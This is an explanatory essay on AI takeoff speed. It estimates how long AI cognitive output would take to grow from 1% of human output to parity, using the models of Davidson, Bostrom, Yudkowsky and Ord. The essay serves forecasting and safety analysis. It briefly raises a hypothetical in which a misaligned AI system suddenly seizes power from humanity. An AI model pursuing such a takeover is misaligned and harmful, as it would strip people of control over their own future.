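# How long AI cognitive output would take to grow from 1% of human output to parity

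## What is being measured, and what 1% and parity mean

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from making a modest contribution to the world's thinking work to making a dominant one. Forecasters disagree widely about its length, partly because they choose different start and end points. One approach measures all thinking work, human and machine, on a single scale. Takeoff starts when AI does 1% as much of this work as people do and ends at parity, when AI does as much as people. Such a model is one-dimensional. It describes AI by a single quantity, so it ignores that AI is ahead of humans on some tasks and behind on others.

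*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Tom Davidson, 2023), which summarizes a long report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), mentions a one-dimensional model that gives half a year to two years. Davidson's own model has a median of about three years, but for a different interval, from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Comparing such figures requires attention to what each one counts.

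### Capabilities and impact

In part one of the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson separates two processes that can run at different speeds. Capabilities takeoff concerns how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff starts when AI has a significant effect on the world, such as adding about $5 trillion a year to world output. It ends when the effect rivals that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, for example by raising the economic growth rate roughly tenfold.

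Either process can move faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns could keep very capable systems out of use for decades. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks nearly all economic use of AI until a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, suddenly takes power from humanity. But firms might adopt strong AI with less delay than they adopted weak AI, and then impact would catch up quickly. Physical equipment also matters, since thinking can't replace the materials in a house. Davidson guesses that if machinery and technology stayed as they are, unlimited thinking work would multiply world output only about fourfold (about sixfold in the summary).

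Davidson considers impact the more important question, but he trusts forecasts of capabilities more, because forecasting impact requires forecasting capabilities and then making further assumptions about regulation, equipment and the labour of fitting AI into firms. But capabilities are harder to measure. Statisticians could observe economic growth rising from 5% to 20% a year, whereas Davidson concedes that his capability measures may involve "made-up concepts derived from a growth model". Those measures include cognitive output, the quantity one-dimensional models are based on.

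### Cognitive output and its unit

Davidson uses "cognitive output" to mean progress per unit of time on software research and in other fields of thought, such as mathematics, strategy and persuasion. He leaves out physical labour because AI without robots cannot do it. Many manual jobs still have a cognitive part, which for a plumber includes looking at and listening to the fault, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do.

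Cognitive output is measured in remote-worker equivalents. Suppose people and AI systems work on a piece of software for a month, and making the same progress in that time without AI would have taken 1,000 people. Their combined output is 1,000 remote-worker equivalents, whether the project employed 900 people or 90. The unit measures value added, so a million copies of an AI system add nothing if their work is useless. Davidson specifies remote workers because, like an AI without a body, they can't do physical work on site.

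In the example, the people and the AI systems produce the 1,000 equivalents jointly. Davidson prefers not to divide the total between them, because there is no clean way to do so while humans and AI complement each other. He gives a case in which output equals the number of humans multiplied by the number of AIs. Ten people and ten AIs would then produce 100 units, but removing either group would reduce output to zero, so all 100 units could equally well be credited to either one.

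Farming is a less artificial example. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, writes that yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up all their machines. They would fall by 100% if the farmers disappeared and the machines stayed. These losses add up to nearly 200% of the harvest, so they can't be used as shares of credit, which must add up to 100%.

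Davidson's solution is to compare the combined output of people and AI in the actual world with what people would produce alone, the human-only output. The human-only case still includes any AI that existed by 2020, since such systems were already part of ordinary work. The uplift, which Davidson calls "value add", is combined output divided by human-only output. An uplift of 2 means the world gets twice as much thinking done as it would without the newer systems.

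### The AI-to-human ratio

A one-dimensional model needs AI output as a number of its own, and it gets one through an assumption. Under additive combination, total output is human output plus AI output, and either can fully replace the other. Let H stand for human-only output and A for AI cognitive output. The AI-to-human ratio is a = A/H, and two other quantities follow from it:

uplift = (H + A)/H = 1 + a

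AI share of total output = A/(H + A) = a/(1 + a)

The interval starts when a is 0.01 and ends at parity, when a is 1. Parity means an uplift of 2 and an AI share of 50%, because humans still produce the other half.

| AI-to-human ratio a | Uplift | AI share of total output | Doublings since a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% | 3.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% | 5.64 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 6.64 |
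| 9 | 10 | 90% | 9.81 |

The last row is there because Davidson proposes a takeoff measure, the time from an uplift of 2 to an uplift of 10. Under additive combination, that period runs from parity to a = 9. It begins when the rise from 1% to parity ends, so an estimate of its length does not tell us how long that rise would take.

Davidson puts world output at about $100 trillion a year, with about half going to human labour, so 1% of that labour is worth roughly $500 billion. This estimate is rough because it treats all paid work as cognitive, but it suggests that 1% would be visible in company accounts. In 2023 he cited valuations of the AI market between $10 billion and $100 billion and concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

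The start of the interval is much harder to date than the end. Human-only output is hypothetical, since nobody can observe a world without the new systems once they are in general use. A 2% error in estimating it would be larger than the entire AI contribution at an uplift of 1.01, but would make little difference at an uplift of 2.

### Other meanings of parity

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, defines parity in research much as above, as the point where AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would (an uplift of 2). Elsewhere, the paper describes parity as the stage at which AI systems can collectively perform almost all the cognitive work in research. This second description concerns the range of tasks AI can do and doesn't specify how much of the work AI does.

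AI can match human experts in ability well before it matches humans in total output. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a starting population of 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts, in a world with about ten million human researchers, so a is only 0.01. AI output has to grow a hundredfold to match that of the human researchers, and a further 800-fold to match that of eight billion people. The order can also reverse under additive combination, because a very large number of systems could bring a to 1 while some tasks remained beyond all of them.

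Davidson says AI can "perform" a task once it has the ability, and can "automate" the task once there is also enough computing power to run copies in place of all the people who do it now. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform virtually all cognitive tasks. The first AGI might exist in very few copies, in which case it would barely change a measure of AI's cognitive output.

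Parity can also refer to one AI system matching one person. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on his blog Overcoming Bias, quotes two of Bostrom's markers. The "human baseline" is the intellectual capability of a representative adult with present-day tools, and the "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, describes the civilization baseline as the level at which a single AI system is as capable as all of human civilization. A single system at the human baseline would contribute about one worker-equivalent, a negligible fraction of human output. The ratio a adds up the output of all AI systems, so it can reach 1 without any one of them approaching the civilization baseline.

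Cotra defines parity in a sector as the point at which removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans. If human and AI output add together, this is the same point as a = 1, because removing the AIs reduces output by a fraction A/(H + A), removing the humans reduces it by H/(H + A), and the two are equal when A equals H.

The uplift measure and Cotra's test no longer agree when human and machine contributions don't simply add together. In farming, for example, if yields would fall by more than 90% without machines, the uplift from machines is more than 10, well above the 2 that marks parity in a one-dimensional model. Yet farm machinery has not come close to parity by Cotra's test, because the machines produce nothing on their own. So an uplift of 2 in some kind of work does not by itself show that AI could carry on half of it alone.

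### The whole economy and AI research

Since a is a ratio, its value depends on which humans are in the denominator. The human baseline is the thinking of billions of people across the whole economy, and of about ten million across all research. For AI research, Cotra puts the number of people in the thousands. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number for frontier AI at probably under 10,000.

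With a baseline of 10,000 workers, the interval in AI research runs from 100 worker-equivalents to 10,000. For research as a whole, it runs from 100,000 to ten million. AI output at parity in AI research would therefore equal 0.1% of the world's human research effort if it transferred perfectly to other fields. But it would transfer imperfectly, since AI worth 10,000 programmers may be worth far fewer biologists. AI companies also have reason to use their computing power for their own research first.

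Because the human baseline in AI research is small, computing power is also unlikely to hold AI below parity there. 80,000 Hours estimates that if current models could match a mid-level engineer, existing datacentres could produce the work of millions of engineers, comparable to 100 assistants for every human researcher. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* likewise expects that, soon after AI can do AI research unaided, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. On these estimates, once AI systems were good enough, the ratio *a* could pass 1 in AI research and reach 100 or more with little new hardware. Neither source gives a date for when systems will be that good.

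Cotra expects that at parity in AI research there will effectively be millions of researchers instead of thousands. If these are literally worker-equivalents, that is an uplift of hundreds of times or more. Her parity would then come well after a = 1, as one would expect if AIs remain poor at some essential subtasks and humans are still hard to do without.

### From growth rate to duration

The rise from a = 0.01 to a = 1 is a factor of 100, or 6.64 doublings. If a grows at a constant rate g, its value after t years is 0.01 × e^(gt), which reaches 1 after

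T = ln(100)/g ≈ 4.61/g years.

Here g is an instantaneous growth rate, not an annual percentage increase. Davidson uses instantaneous rates because the rates of factors that are multiplied together can be added. A quantity that triples each year grows by 200% a year, but its g is ln(3), or 1.10. Using 2 instead of 1.10 in the formula would give 2.3 years instead of the correct 4.2.

| Growth of a per year | g | Doubling time | Time from 1% to parity | a one year before parity |
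|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | 0.33 |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 2 years | 0.10 |
| 100-fold | 4.61 | 1.8 months | 1 year | 0.01 |

Strictly, g is the growth rate of AI output minus that of human output, but human output grows too slowly to make much difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse put growth in the number of effective human researchers at no more than 4% a year. If AI output triples each year, parity takes 4.3 years when human output grows by 4% a year and 4.2 years when it stays constant.

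The choice of starting point matters more. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% lengthens the interval by 50%, and starting at 10% halves it. Davidson calls his startpoint of 20% of tasks fairly arbitrary. He rejected 5% as too low because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for it, and the same objection applies to starting at 1% of output. Constant growth is also a simplification. If AI work speeds up AI development, g rises and later doublings take less time.

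The interval matters because it is the time between AI work becoming noticeable and AI work matching all human work. Davidson says a shorter takeoff would leave less time for responding to clear evidence of danger, for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and for AI progress to spread beyond a few leading developers. The last column of the table shows how much AI does a year before parity. With threefold annual growth, it already does a third as much thinking work as humanity, which few people could overlook, while with hundredfold growth it does 1% as much.

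## Bostrom's 2014 equation: outside effort plus the system's own effort

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gave a short equation for how work done by AI feeds back into AI development. He wanted to know how long a machine would take to get from human-level intelligence to far beyond it, but the equation also applies to the earlier period, when AI output is still below human output.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

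A system's intelligence, I, grows at a rate that depends on two things:

dI/dt = O/R

O is optimisation power, the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Doubling O or halving R doubles the speed of improvement. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure intelligence, effort and recalcitrance.

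Recalcitrance usually rises as engineers use up the easiest improvements, but it can also fall. In a jigsaw puzzle, the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few gaps remain. Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might drop around human level. If the software runs on an ordinary PC, a million dollars would buy enough hardware to scale it up thousands of times. A system that had just learned to read with understanding could work through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Earlier progress might also have been hidden, because a general reasoning component can improve for years without affecting results as long as an older, specialised component still gives better answers. Once the general component overtakes it, the whole system starts to improve quickly.

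A commenter in the reading group *Superintelligence 6* thought this case was weak because the spare hardware and unread text had probably already been used up, and were one-off gains anyway. The objection looks right for text. Developers train language models on much of the internet from the start, so no large store of unread text is left to cause a later jump.

### Outside effort and the crossover

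Bostrom splits optimisation power into three parts:

O = O_system + O_project + O_world

Effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the team building it, and the rest of the world, which helps through things like better chips and published research. Adding the three assumes that the effect of each doesn't depend on the other two.

The crossover is the point at which the system starts contributing more to its own improvement than the two outside sources combined. People drive most of the progress until then. After that, any gain in the system's capability brings a roughly proportional gain in the effort to improve it further.

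If human effort (O_project + O_world) is fixed at 1, then O_system is the AI-to-human ratio a, and the crossover is parity. This parity is in the work of improving AI, not in the whole economy, and Bostrom has a single system in mind, not all AI systems together. In an endnote, he allows that the crossover may be gradual, with the system outperforming the outside researchers on more and more tasks.

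Bostrom's takeoff categories describe how long a system takes to go from the human baseline to far above the civilization baseline, not from 1% of human output to parity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

### If recalcitrance is constant

In the simpler of his two worked examples, Bostrom keeps recalcitrance constant and assumes that the AI does all the work and devotes all its intelligence to improving itself. Then dI/dt = I/k, where k is a constant, and the solution is exponential growth:

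I = A·e^(t/k)

with A as the starting level. This leaves out human effort, which before the crossover is most of the effort. Putting it back gives

da/dt = r(1 + a)

where the 1 stands for people, the a for AI systems, and r is 1/R. The quantity 1 + a now grows exponentially at rate r. Between the start of the interval and parity it rises from 1.01 to 2, which takes

T = ln(2/1.01)/r ≈ 0.68/r years.

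Without human effort the same rise would take 4.61/r, almost seven times as long.

In this version, r is the amount by which a would rise each year if only people did the work. Suppose r is 0.1, so people alone would need ten years to bring AI from nothing to parity. With AI systems helping, the rise from 1% to parity takes 6.8 years. The doubling from 1% to 2% takes about five weeks, and the doubling from 50% to 100% takes almost three years.

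This version fits the early period poorly. Extrapolated backwards, it puts AI output at zero only five weeks before the 1% mark, although AI research is many decades old. A lower r lengthens that gap, but the time from zero to 1% is always about a seventieth of the time from 1% to parity. Constant recalcitrance might describe a short stretch near parity, but it describes the whole interval poorly, and Bostrom himself calls it "a rather special case".

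### If recalcitrance falls as the system improves

Bostrom's other example starts from a steady amount of outside effort, c, that doubles the system's capability every 18 months. If the same effort keeps producing larger absolute gains, recalcitrance must be falling, in this case in inverse proportion to I. Adding the system's own effort gives

dI/dt = (c + I)·I

After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. In Bostrom's example, capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months (17.97 is more accurate) and becomes infinite at 18. Physical limits would constrain growth before then, and he offers both examples "for illustration only".

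With human effort fixed at 1, the equation becomes

da/dt = r·a(1 + a)

Here r is the proportional growth rate of a under human effort alone. The AI share of the total, a/(1 + a), grows exponentially at exactly this rate. It has to rise from 0.99% to 50%, a factor of 50.5, so

T = ln(50.5)/r ≈ 3.9/r years.

With Bostrom's doubling time of 18 months, r is 0.46 and AI output takes eight and a half years to grow from 1% of human output to parity. That is more than five times as long as the year and a half it then takes to go from parity to infinity. People still do nearly all the work for most of those eight and a half years. If the AI systems contributed nothing to their own improvement, reaching parity would take ten years, so the feedback saves only about 18 months.

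| | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | da/dt = r(1 + a) | da/dt = r·a(1 + a) |
| Meaning of r | Yearly rise in a from human effort alone | Growth rate of a from human effort alone |
| Growth rate of a at 1% | 101r | 1.01r |
| Growth rate of a at parity | 2r | 2r |
| Time from 1% to parity | 0.68/r | 3.9/r |

Constant recalcitrance gives the shorter interval, as in the last row, only if r is the same number in both equations, which assumes that AI output grows equally fast at parity in both. If the two versions instead have the same growth rate at the start, with AI output doubling every 18 months when a is 0.01, falling recalcitrance still gives about eight and a half years, but constant recalcitrance gives about 150 years.

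An observer could distinguish constant from falling recalcitrance fairly early. By the time AI output reached 5% of human output, its growth rate would have dropped by almost four-fifths if recalcitrance were constant, but risen slightly if recalcitrance were falling.

Both equations also assume that better AI systems contribute to research the moment they exist. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* points out that every such feedback loop has time lags, which make an extremely sudden switch from human-driven to AI-driven progress unlikely. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and proves that capability can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Bostrom's explosion at 18 months therefore depends on treating improvement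 as continuous.

Lags matter much less before parity. If the AI contribution to research in Bostrom's example rose only once every 18 months, when a new generation of systems took over, going from 1% to parity would take 107 months instead of 102.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), examines whether recalcitrance rises or falls. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking capacity a system gains by using its existing capacity to improve itself.

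Bostrom illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Chicago k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled only every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons appeared after a delay. It would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k and no delayed neutrons. The speed of a feedback process therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much each round produces.

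Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. With k below 1, each gain takes exponentially more effort than the last and self-improvement fizzles out. With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually across the whole economy, a view he attributes to Hanson. With k far above 1 and short delays, a single system improves explosively.

He thinks the explosion is more likely, largely because of how humans evolved. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In Bostrom's terms, a fairly steady outside effort kept producing substantial gains, so recalcitrance can't have risen steeply. Natural selection also could not use the brains it produced to design better ones, whereas an AI could use each improvement at once to make the next.

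A simpler version of the argument uses computer chips. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, researchers running on those computers would need 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the next and four and a half for the one after. As the doublings continue, the total time approaches 36 months. Yudkowsky trusts the conclusion that progress would speed up, but not the specific number. The calculation assumes that computers do all the research from the start, so it covers the time after parity.

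The same is true of his prediction that a self-improving system working without outside help will either get stuck or break through, with little room in between. In Bostrom's equation, people supply at least half the effort until parity, so they can keep improving a system that would get stuck by itself.

Computer chess is evidence on the other side, because exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Yudkowsky notes this himself, but he also notes that better algorithms can do far more than extra hardware. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than IBM's Deep Blue while using a fifth of the computing power.

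A more basic difficulty, which Ord raises, is that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Linear progress in Elo is therefore exponential progress in strength, and chess gives no reason to prefer either scale. Bostrom's examples avoid this ambiguity by measuring intelligence as the amount of design effort a system can supply, which is also what *a* measures. But a chess rating can't be converted into research effort, so we can learn little from chess about how *R* behaves in these equations.

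### The missing measurements

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky estimates r, R or k for AI from data. Bostrom comes closest with his doubling time of 18 months, which he describes as roughly in line with Moore's law (the historical trend in computing power) combined with better software. In an endnote he concedes that chipmakers also spent more and hired more people over the years, so Moore's law alone overstates the progress that constant effort would have produced. He suggests that software gains may make up the difference, but he doesn't do the calculation.

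Yudkowsky imagines a critic objecting that we can count the transistors on a chip, but "Who measures knowledge?" Hanson made a similar point in debate with him, arguing that people should show new abstractions are useful in familiar cases before applying them to a distant future.

Yudkowsky replies that extending a measured trend is also a theory, and a bad one if the researchers behind the trend change. Minds running a million times faster than ours would fit as much thinking time into about 21 hours as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing, so it would be odd to expect them to need another 18 months for the next generation of chips. This is a good reply to anyone who would hold the growth rate fixed, but it doesn't give a value for r. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his model makes "only vague qualitative predictions".

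He proposes that researchers write out each position as a set of growth curves, state which historical observations would rule those curves out, and work out what the remaining curves predict. Even then, he expects a few yes-or-no answers rather than a narrow range of dates.

Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may change later. The time from 1% to parity is easier to estimate, since it depends only on how fast AI output grows within that range. But someone who had measured growth up to 5% would still have to guess how recalcitrance would change over the more than four doublings left before parity.

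## Davidson's one-dimensional model of 2023: half a year to two years

Davidson describes his 2023 work as a way of adding numerical predictions to Yudkowsky's account of self-improving AI, which has none. He estimates how fast spending, chips and algorithms improve, then calculates how long a takeoff would last at those rates. Most of the work concerns his task-based model, in which AI becomes able to do different tasks at different times. He gives the one-dimensional model two sentences in his summary, in a list of the best arguments for a fast takeoff. They state its range of half a year to two years and its main flaw, that AI will probably surpass humans on some tasks long before others.

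The summary contains no equations for this model and doesn't state where its takeoff starts or ends. Davidson covers the model in a separate section, "Takeoff speeds are faster according to a one-dimensional model of takeoff". The derivation below is a reconstruction that assumes takeoff runs from 1% of human output to parity and uses growth rates Davidson estimated for his task-based model.

The single dimension is probably general intelligence, judging by a companion blog post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In it, Davidson argues that AI able to do every cognitive task might be only slightly harder to build than AI able to do a fifth of them. Part of his evidence is that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees, although human brains are only about three times as large. He points out that such comparisons treat intelligence as a single spectrum,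 and adds in a footnote that his one-dimensional model gives a faster takeoff. The task-based model also ranks AI systems on one scale, the computing power used to train them, but AI masters some tasks much earlier on that scale than others.

### What the range requires

If AI output takes two years to grow from 1% of human output to parity, it grows tenfold a year. If it takes half a year, it grows at a rate of 10,000-fold a year, doubling about every four weeks. At that rate, AI output would be 0.01% of human output a year before parity.

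Neither the half-year nor the two-year estimate requires a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds*, a blog post about Davidson's work, compares takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but very steep.

### More copies

AI output is the number of copies running multiplied by the output of each copy, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. The number of copies depends on how much companies spend on running AI, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how much computing power each copy needs.

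In a worked example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year, computing power per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. These instantaneous rates add up to 110%, so the total triples each year.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Software progress means improvements in those algorithms, and Davidson treats a doubling of software as equivalent to a doubling of the number of chips. His estimates apply to the period after companies and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth, when he expects investment to rise faster than it did before 2023.

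| Source of growth | Doubling time | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide spending on AI chips | 3 years | 0.23 |
| Computing power per dollar | about 3 years at first | 0.23 |
| Software | 2.2 years | 0.31 |
| Total effective compute | 11 months | 0.77 |

Davidson derives the hardware and software rates from past returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has yielded roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. He expects annual spending on this research to grow at 17% a year after the wake-up, up from 5%. But the growth rate of cumulative spending would take about eight years to pass 10%, so chips improve at a fairly ordinary pace at first. In software, each doubling of cumulative spending has yielded about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so if cumulative spending grows at 25% a year, software improves at 31%.

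If AI output grew only through more copies, at the total rate of 0.77, it would take six years to rise from 1% to parity, three times the upper end of Davidson's range.

The software figure is the least certain of the three. Most measurements in particular fields show algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years. Davidson assumes a past doubling time of two and a half years for the algorithms that matter most, which he calls conservative. Elsewhere in the summary, however, he says AI software doubles roughly once a year. With yearly doubling, the total growth rate becomes 1.15 and the interval shrinks to four years, which is still twice the two-year upper end.

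A one-off jump in spending could shorten the interval further. Davidson thought in 2023 that AI investment was low enough to rise by a factor of 10 to 100 very quickly. A tenfold jump in spending on running AI would provide half of the doublings between 1% and parity. But if a company had already made that jump before AI reached 1% of human output, it would not shorten the interval.

### Better copies

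A developer can also use extra computing power to train a better system. Better systems usually cost more to run, so the developer gets fewer copies for the same money. Suppose ten times as much training produces a system that costs three times as much to run. If each copy does three times as much work as before, total output stays the same. If each copy does thirty times as much, total output rises tenfold for the same running cost.

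Let F be this gain in total output, from a fixed amount of computing power for running AI, when the computing power used in training rises tenfold. If F is above 1, a better system is worth more than the additional copies of the old one that the same running costs would buy. The growth rate of AI output is then

g = (growth rate of compute for running AI) + log₁₀(F) × (growth rate of compute for training)

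where both kinds of compute are effective compute.

Training compute can grow faster than total compute for a while, because developers can use a growing share of the world's AI chips for their biggest training run. Davidson estimates that human investment alone would increase effective training compute about fivefold a year at first, and about 2.5-fold a year once that share stopped rising.

A rough value for F comes from cases where AI systems make up for less training by using more computing power on each problem. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on maths problems, in which generating 100 solutions and choosing the best one improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. The larger model uses roughly 30 times as much computing power per attempt, so one attempt matches the smaller model's 100 with about a third of the computing power. Training it would take between 30 and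 900 times as much computing power, depending on whether the training data grew along with the model. This gives an F between 1.5 and 2.3.

Davidson's own examples imply much higher values of F. He suggests that giving a system 100 times as long to think might make up for a training run ten times too small for AGI. If ten times as much training goes with a model about three times larger, F is about 32. In a footnote, he imagines making up for a hundredfold shortfall in training with a hundredfold increase in the computing power for running the system, which makes F 10.

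| Assumption | F | Time from 1% to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Better systems bring no net gain | 1 | 6.0 years |
| OpenAI's maths result | 1.5 to 2.3 | 4.4 to 3.4 years |
| Davidson's footnote | 10 | 1.9 years |
| Davidson's example of longer thinking | 32 | 1.4 years |

These times use a growth rate of 0.77 for running compute and fivefold growth per year for training compute. The interval falls within Davidson's range if F is 10 or more, but only the maths result is a measurement.

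Maths probably makes additional attempts look more useful than they are in most work. Checking a mathematical solution is often easier than finding one, so a weak system can try 100 times and keep its best answer. If nobody can tell which of 100 business strategies is best, the extra attempts add little, and a system that finds a good strategy the first time is worth far more. In routine work such as transcribing speech, once a small model is good enough, a larger one mainly adds cost, and F can fall below 1. A one-dimensional model has to use one value of F for all of this work.

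### The two ends of the range

If F is 10 and training and running compute grow at the same rate, a tenfold increase in both raises AI output a hundredfold, which takes it from 1% of human output to parity. A factor of ten comes from running more copies and another from the copies being better. The interval therefore lasts as long as effective compute takes to grow tenfold, which is two years if it grows by a factor of 3.2 a year and half a year if it grows by a factor of 100 a year.

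Davidson's growth rates for effective compute match these figures fairly well. He estimates that human investment alone would multiply effective compute by five a year at first and by two and a half a year later, which gives 1.4 and 2.5 years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* he says that effective training compute will probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow 100-fold, which would give half a year. The match may be a coincidence, since Davidson doesn't connect these growth rates to the one-dimensional model, but his published assumptions can produce the range.

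Comparisons between people also suggest that a tenfold increase in effective compute could be enough. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites studies in which a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. Davidson extrapolates this to AI and finds that a model ten times larger would gain about 110 points, taking it from an IQ of 45, too low for most paid work, to 155. Under Chinchilla scaling, a standard rule for training language models, a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much training compute.

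Davidson then gives two reasons why less training compute might be enough. First, people with larger brains don't get extra years of experience to learn from, so perhaps training compute needs to grow only in proportion to model size. Second, the relevant range might be narrower, from an IQ of 70 to 125. Either change reduces the factor of 100 to about 10, and both together reduce it to about 3. At fivefold growth a year, factors of 100, 10 and 3 take 2.9, 1.4 and 0.7 years respectively.

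This is weak evidence about AI. IQ scores rank people, but measuring cognitive output would require knowing how many people with an IQ of 70 equal one person with an IQ of 125, and nobody has shown that. Davidson himself calls the extrapolation heroic, and points out that a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head.

Board games are closer to one-dimensional, because each player has a single rating. Davidson estimates from the results of DeepMind's Go programs that four to nine doublings of training compute separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Those doublings would take 1.7 to 3.9 years if training compute grew fivefold a year. But the research group AI Impacts found that AI took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts.

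Davidson suggests several explanations. Investment grew more slowly in those years, and AI did not help with the research. The range that matters for the economy may also be the range among professionals, which is much narrower than the range from amateur to champion. These points may well explain the difference, but they also mean that a short takeoff depends on rapid growth in inputs as well as a narrow human range.

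The half-year end is harder to defend than the two-year end. In Davidson's post, takeoffs of under a year depend heavily on developers using a larger share of the world's chips for training. That increases training compute but doesn't provide chips for running more copies. If training compute grew 100-fold a year and running compute grew at the earlier rate of 0.77, parity would take about ten months even with F at 10.

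Large training runs can also last several months, which Davidson mentions as a possible bottleneck after AGI. In half a year, developers might complete only one or two generations of systems. Most of the rise would then come in one or two steps as new systems became available, and the smooth curve in the equations would only approximate it.

### When AI helps with the research

The growth rates for human investment assume that people do all the research. Under additive combination, the total research effort is 1 + a times what people would do alone. If software progress is proportional to research effort, then

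da/dt = a(c + s(1 + a))

Here c is the growth rate of AI output from hardware and spending, and s is the growth rate that human researchers alone would achieve through software. When c is zero, this is Bostrom's equation for falling recalcitrance, with s in place of r. Adding c accounts for growth whose rate doesn't depend on how much research AI does.

Writing k for c + s, the growth rate without any help from AI, the equation becomes da/dt = a(k + sa). Dividing both sides by a(k + sa) and integrating gives

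t = (1/k) × ln[a/(k + sa)] + constant

Subtracting the value at a = 0.01 from the value at a = 1 gives the time from 1% to parity:

T = ln[100(k + 0.01s)/(k + s)]/k

If c and s are both 1 per year, T is 2.10 years, compared with 2.30 years if AI did no research. The reduction is larger when software accounts for more of the growth.

| c | s | T without AI research | T with AI research | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
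| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.30 years | 2.19 years | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.30 years | 2.10 years | 9% |
| 0 | 2 | 2.30 years | 1.96 years | 15% |

In this equation, the feedback shortens the interval by at most 15%, whatever the growth rates. A two-year takeoff would still take at least 1.7 years, so the feedback cannot explain the half-year end of the range. With Davidson's growth rates and an F of 10, it shortens the interval from 1.93 years to 1.83.

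As in Bostrom's example, research done by AI shortens the interval only slightly, because people do most of the work for most of it. Half of the doublings have happened by the time AI reaches 10% of human output. When c and s are both 1, growing from 1% to 10% takes 1.13 years, barely less than the 1.15 years it would take without feedback. Growing from 10% to parity takes 0.97 years.

The effect is much larger after parity. In the same example, the next hundredfold increase, to 100 times human output, takes six and a half months instead of 2.3 years. An estimate of how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it is therefore little help in estimating how long it took to reach human level.

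AI could also speed up the growth from hardware and spending, for example by designing chips or earning money that companies spend on more computing power. If c also grew in proportion to 1 + a, the whole growth rate would be k(1 + a), and the saving would be 15% for any mix of c and s.

### Diminishing returns to research

The equation assumes that twice the research effort always brings twice the software progress. Davidson expects less than that, for two reasons.

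One is that research gets harder as the easiest improvements run out. If each doubling of cumulative research brings 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, each software doubling takes about 1.74 times as much research as the one before. Human researchers already face this problem, and the estimate of s allows for it. But AI systems would add to the stock of past research faster than people alone would, so they would reach the harder problems sooner.

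The model can include this by dividing the term s(1 + a) by x, the ratio of cumulative research to what it would have been without AI. With c and s at 1 and returns of 1.25, parity then takes 2.16 years, about three weeks longer than without the correction. Cumulative research at parity is only about 25% larger than it would have been without AI, because most of the AI contribution comes late.

The other reason is that many researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. Davidson notes that ten researchers make more progress in ten years than 100 researchers make in one. If progress rises only with the square root of effort, doubling the effort makes research 41% faster, and the original equation gives 2.20 years.

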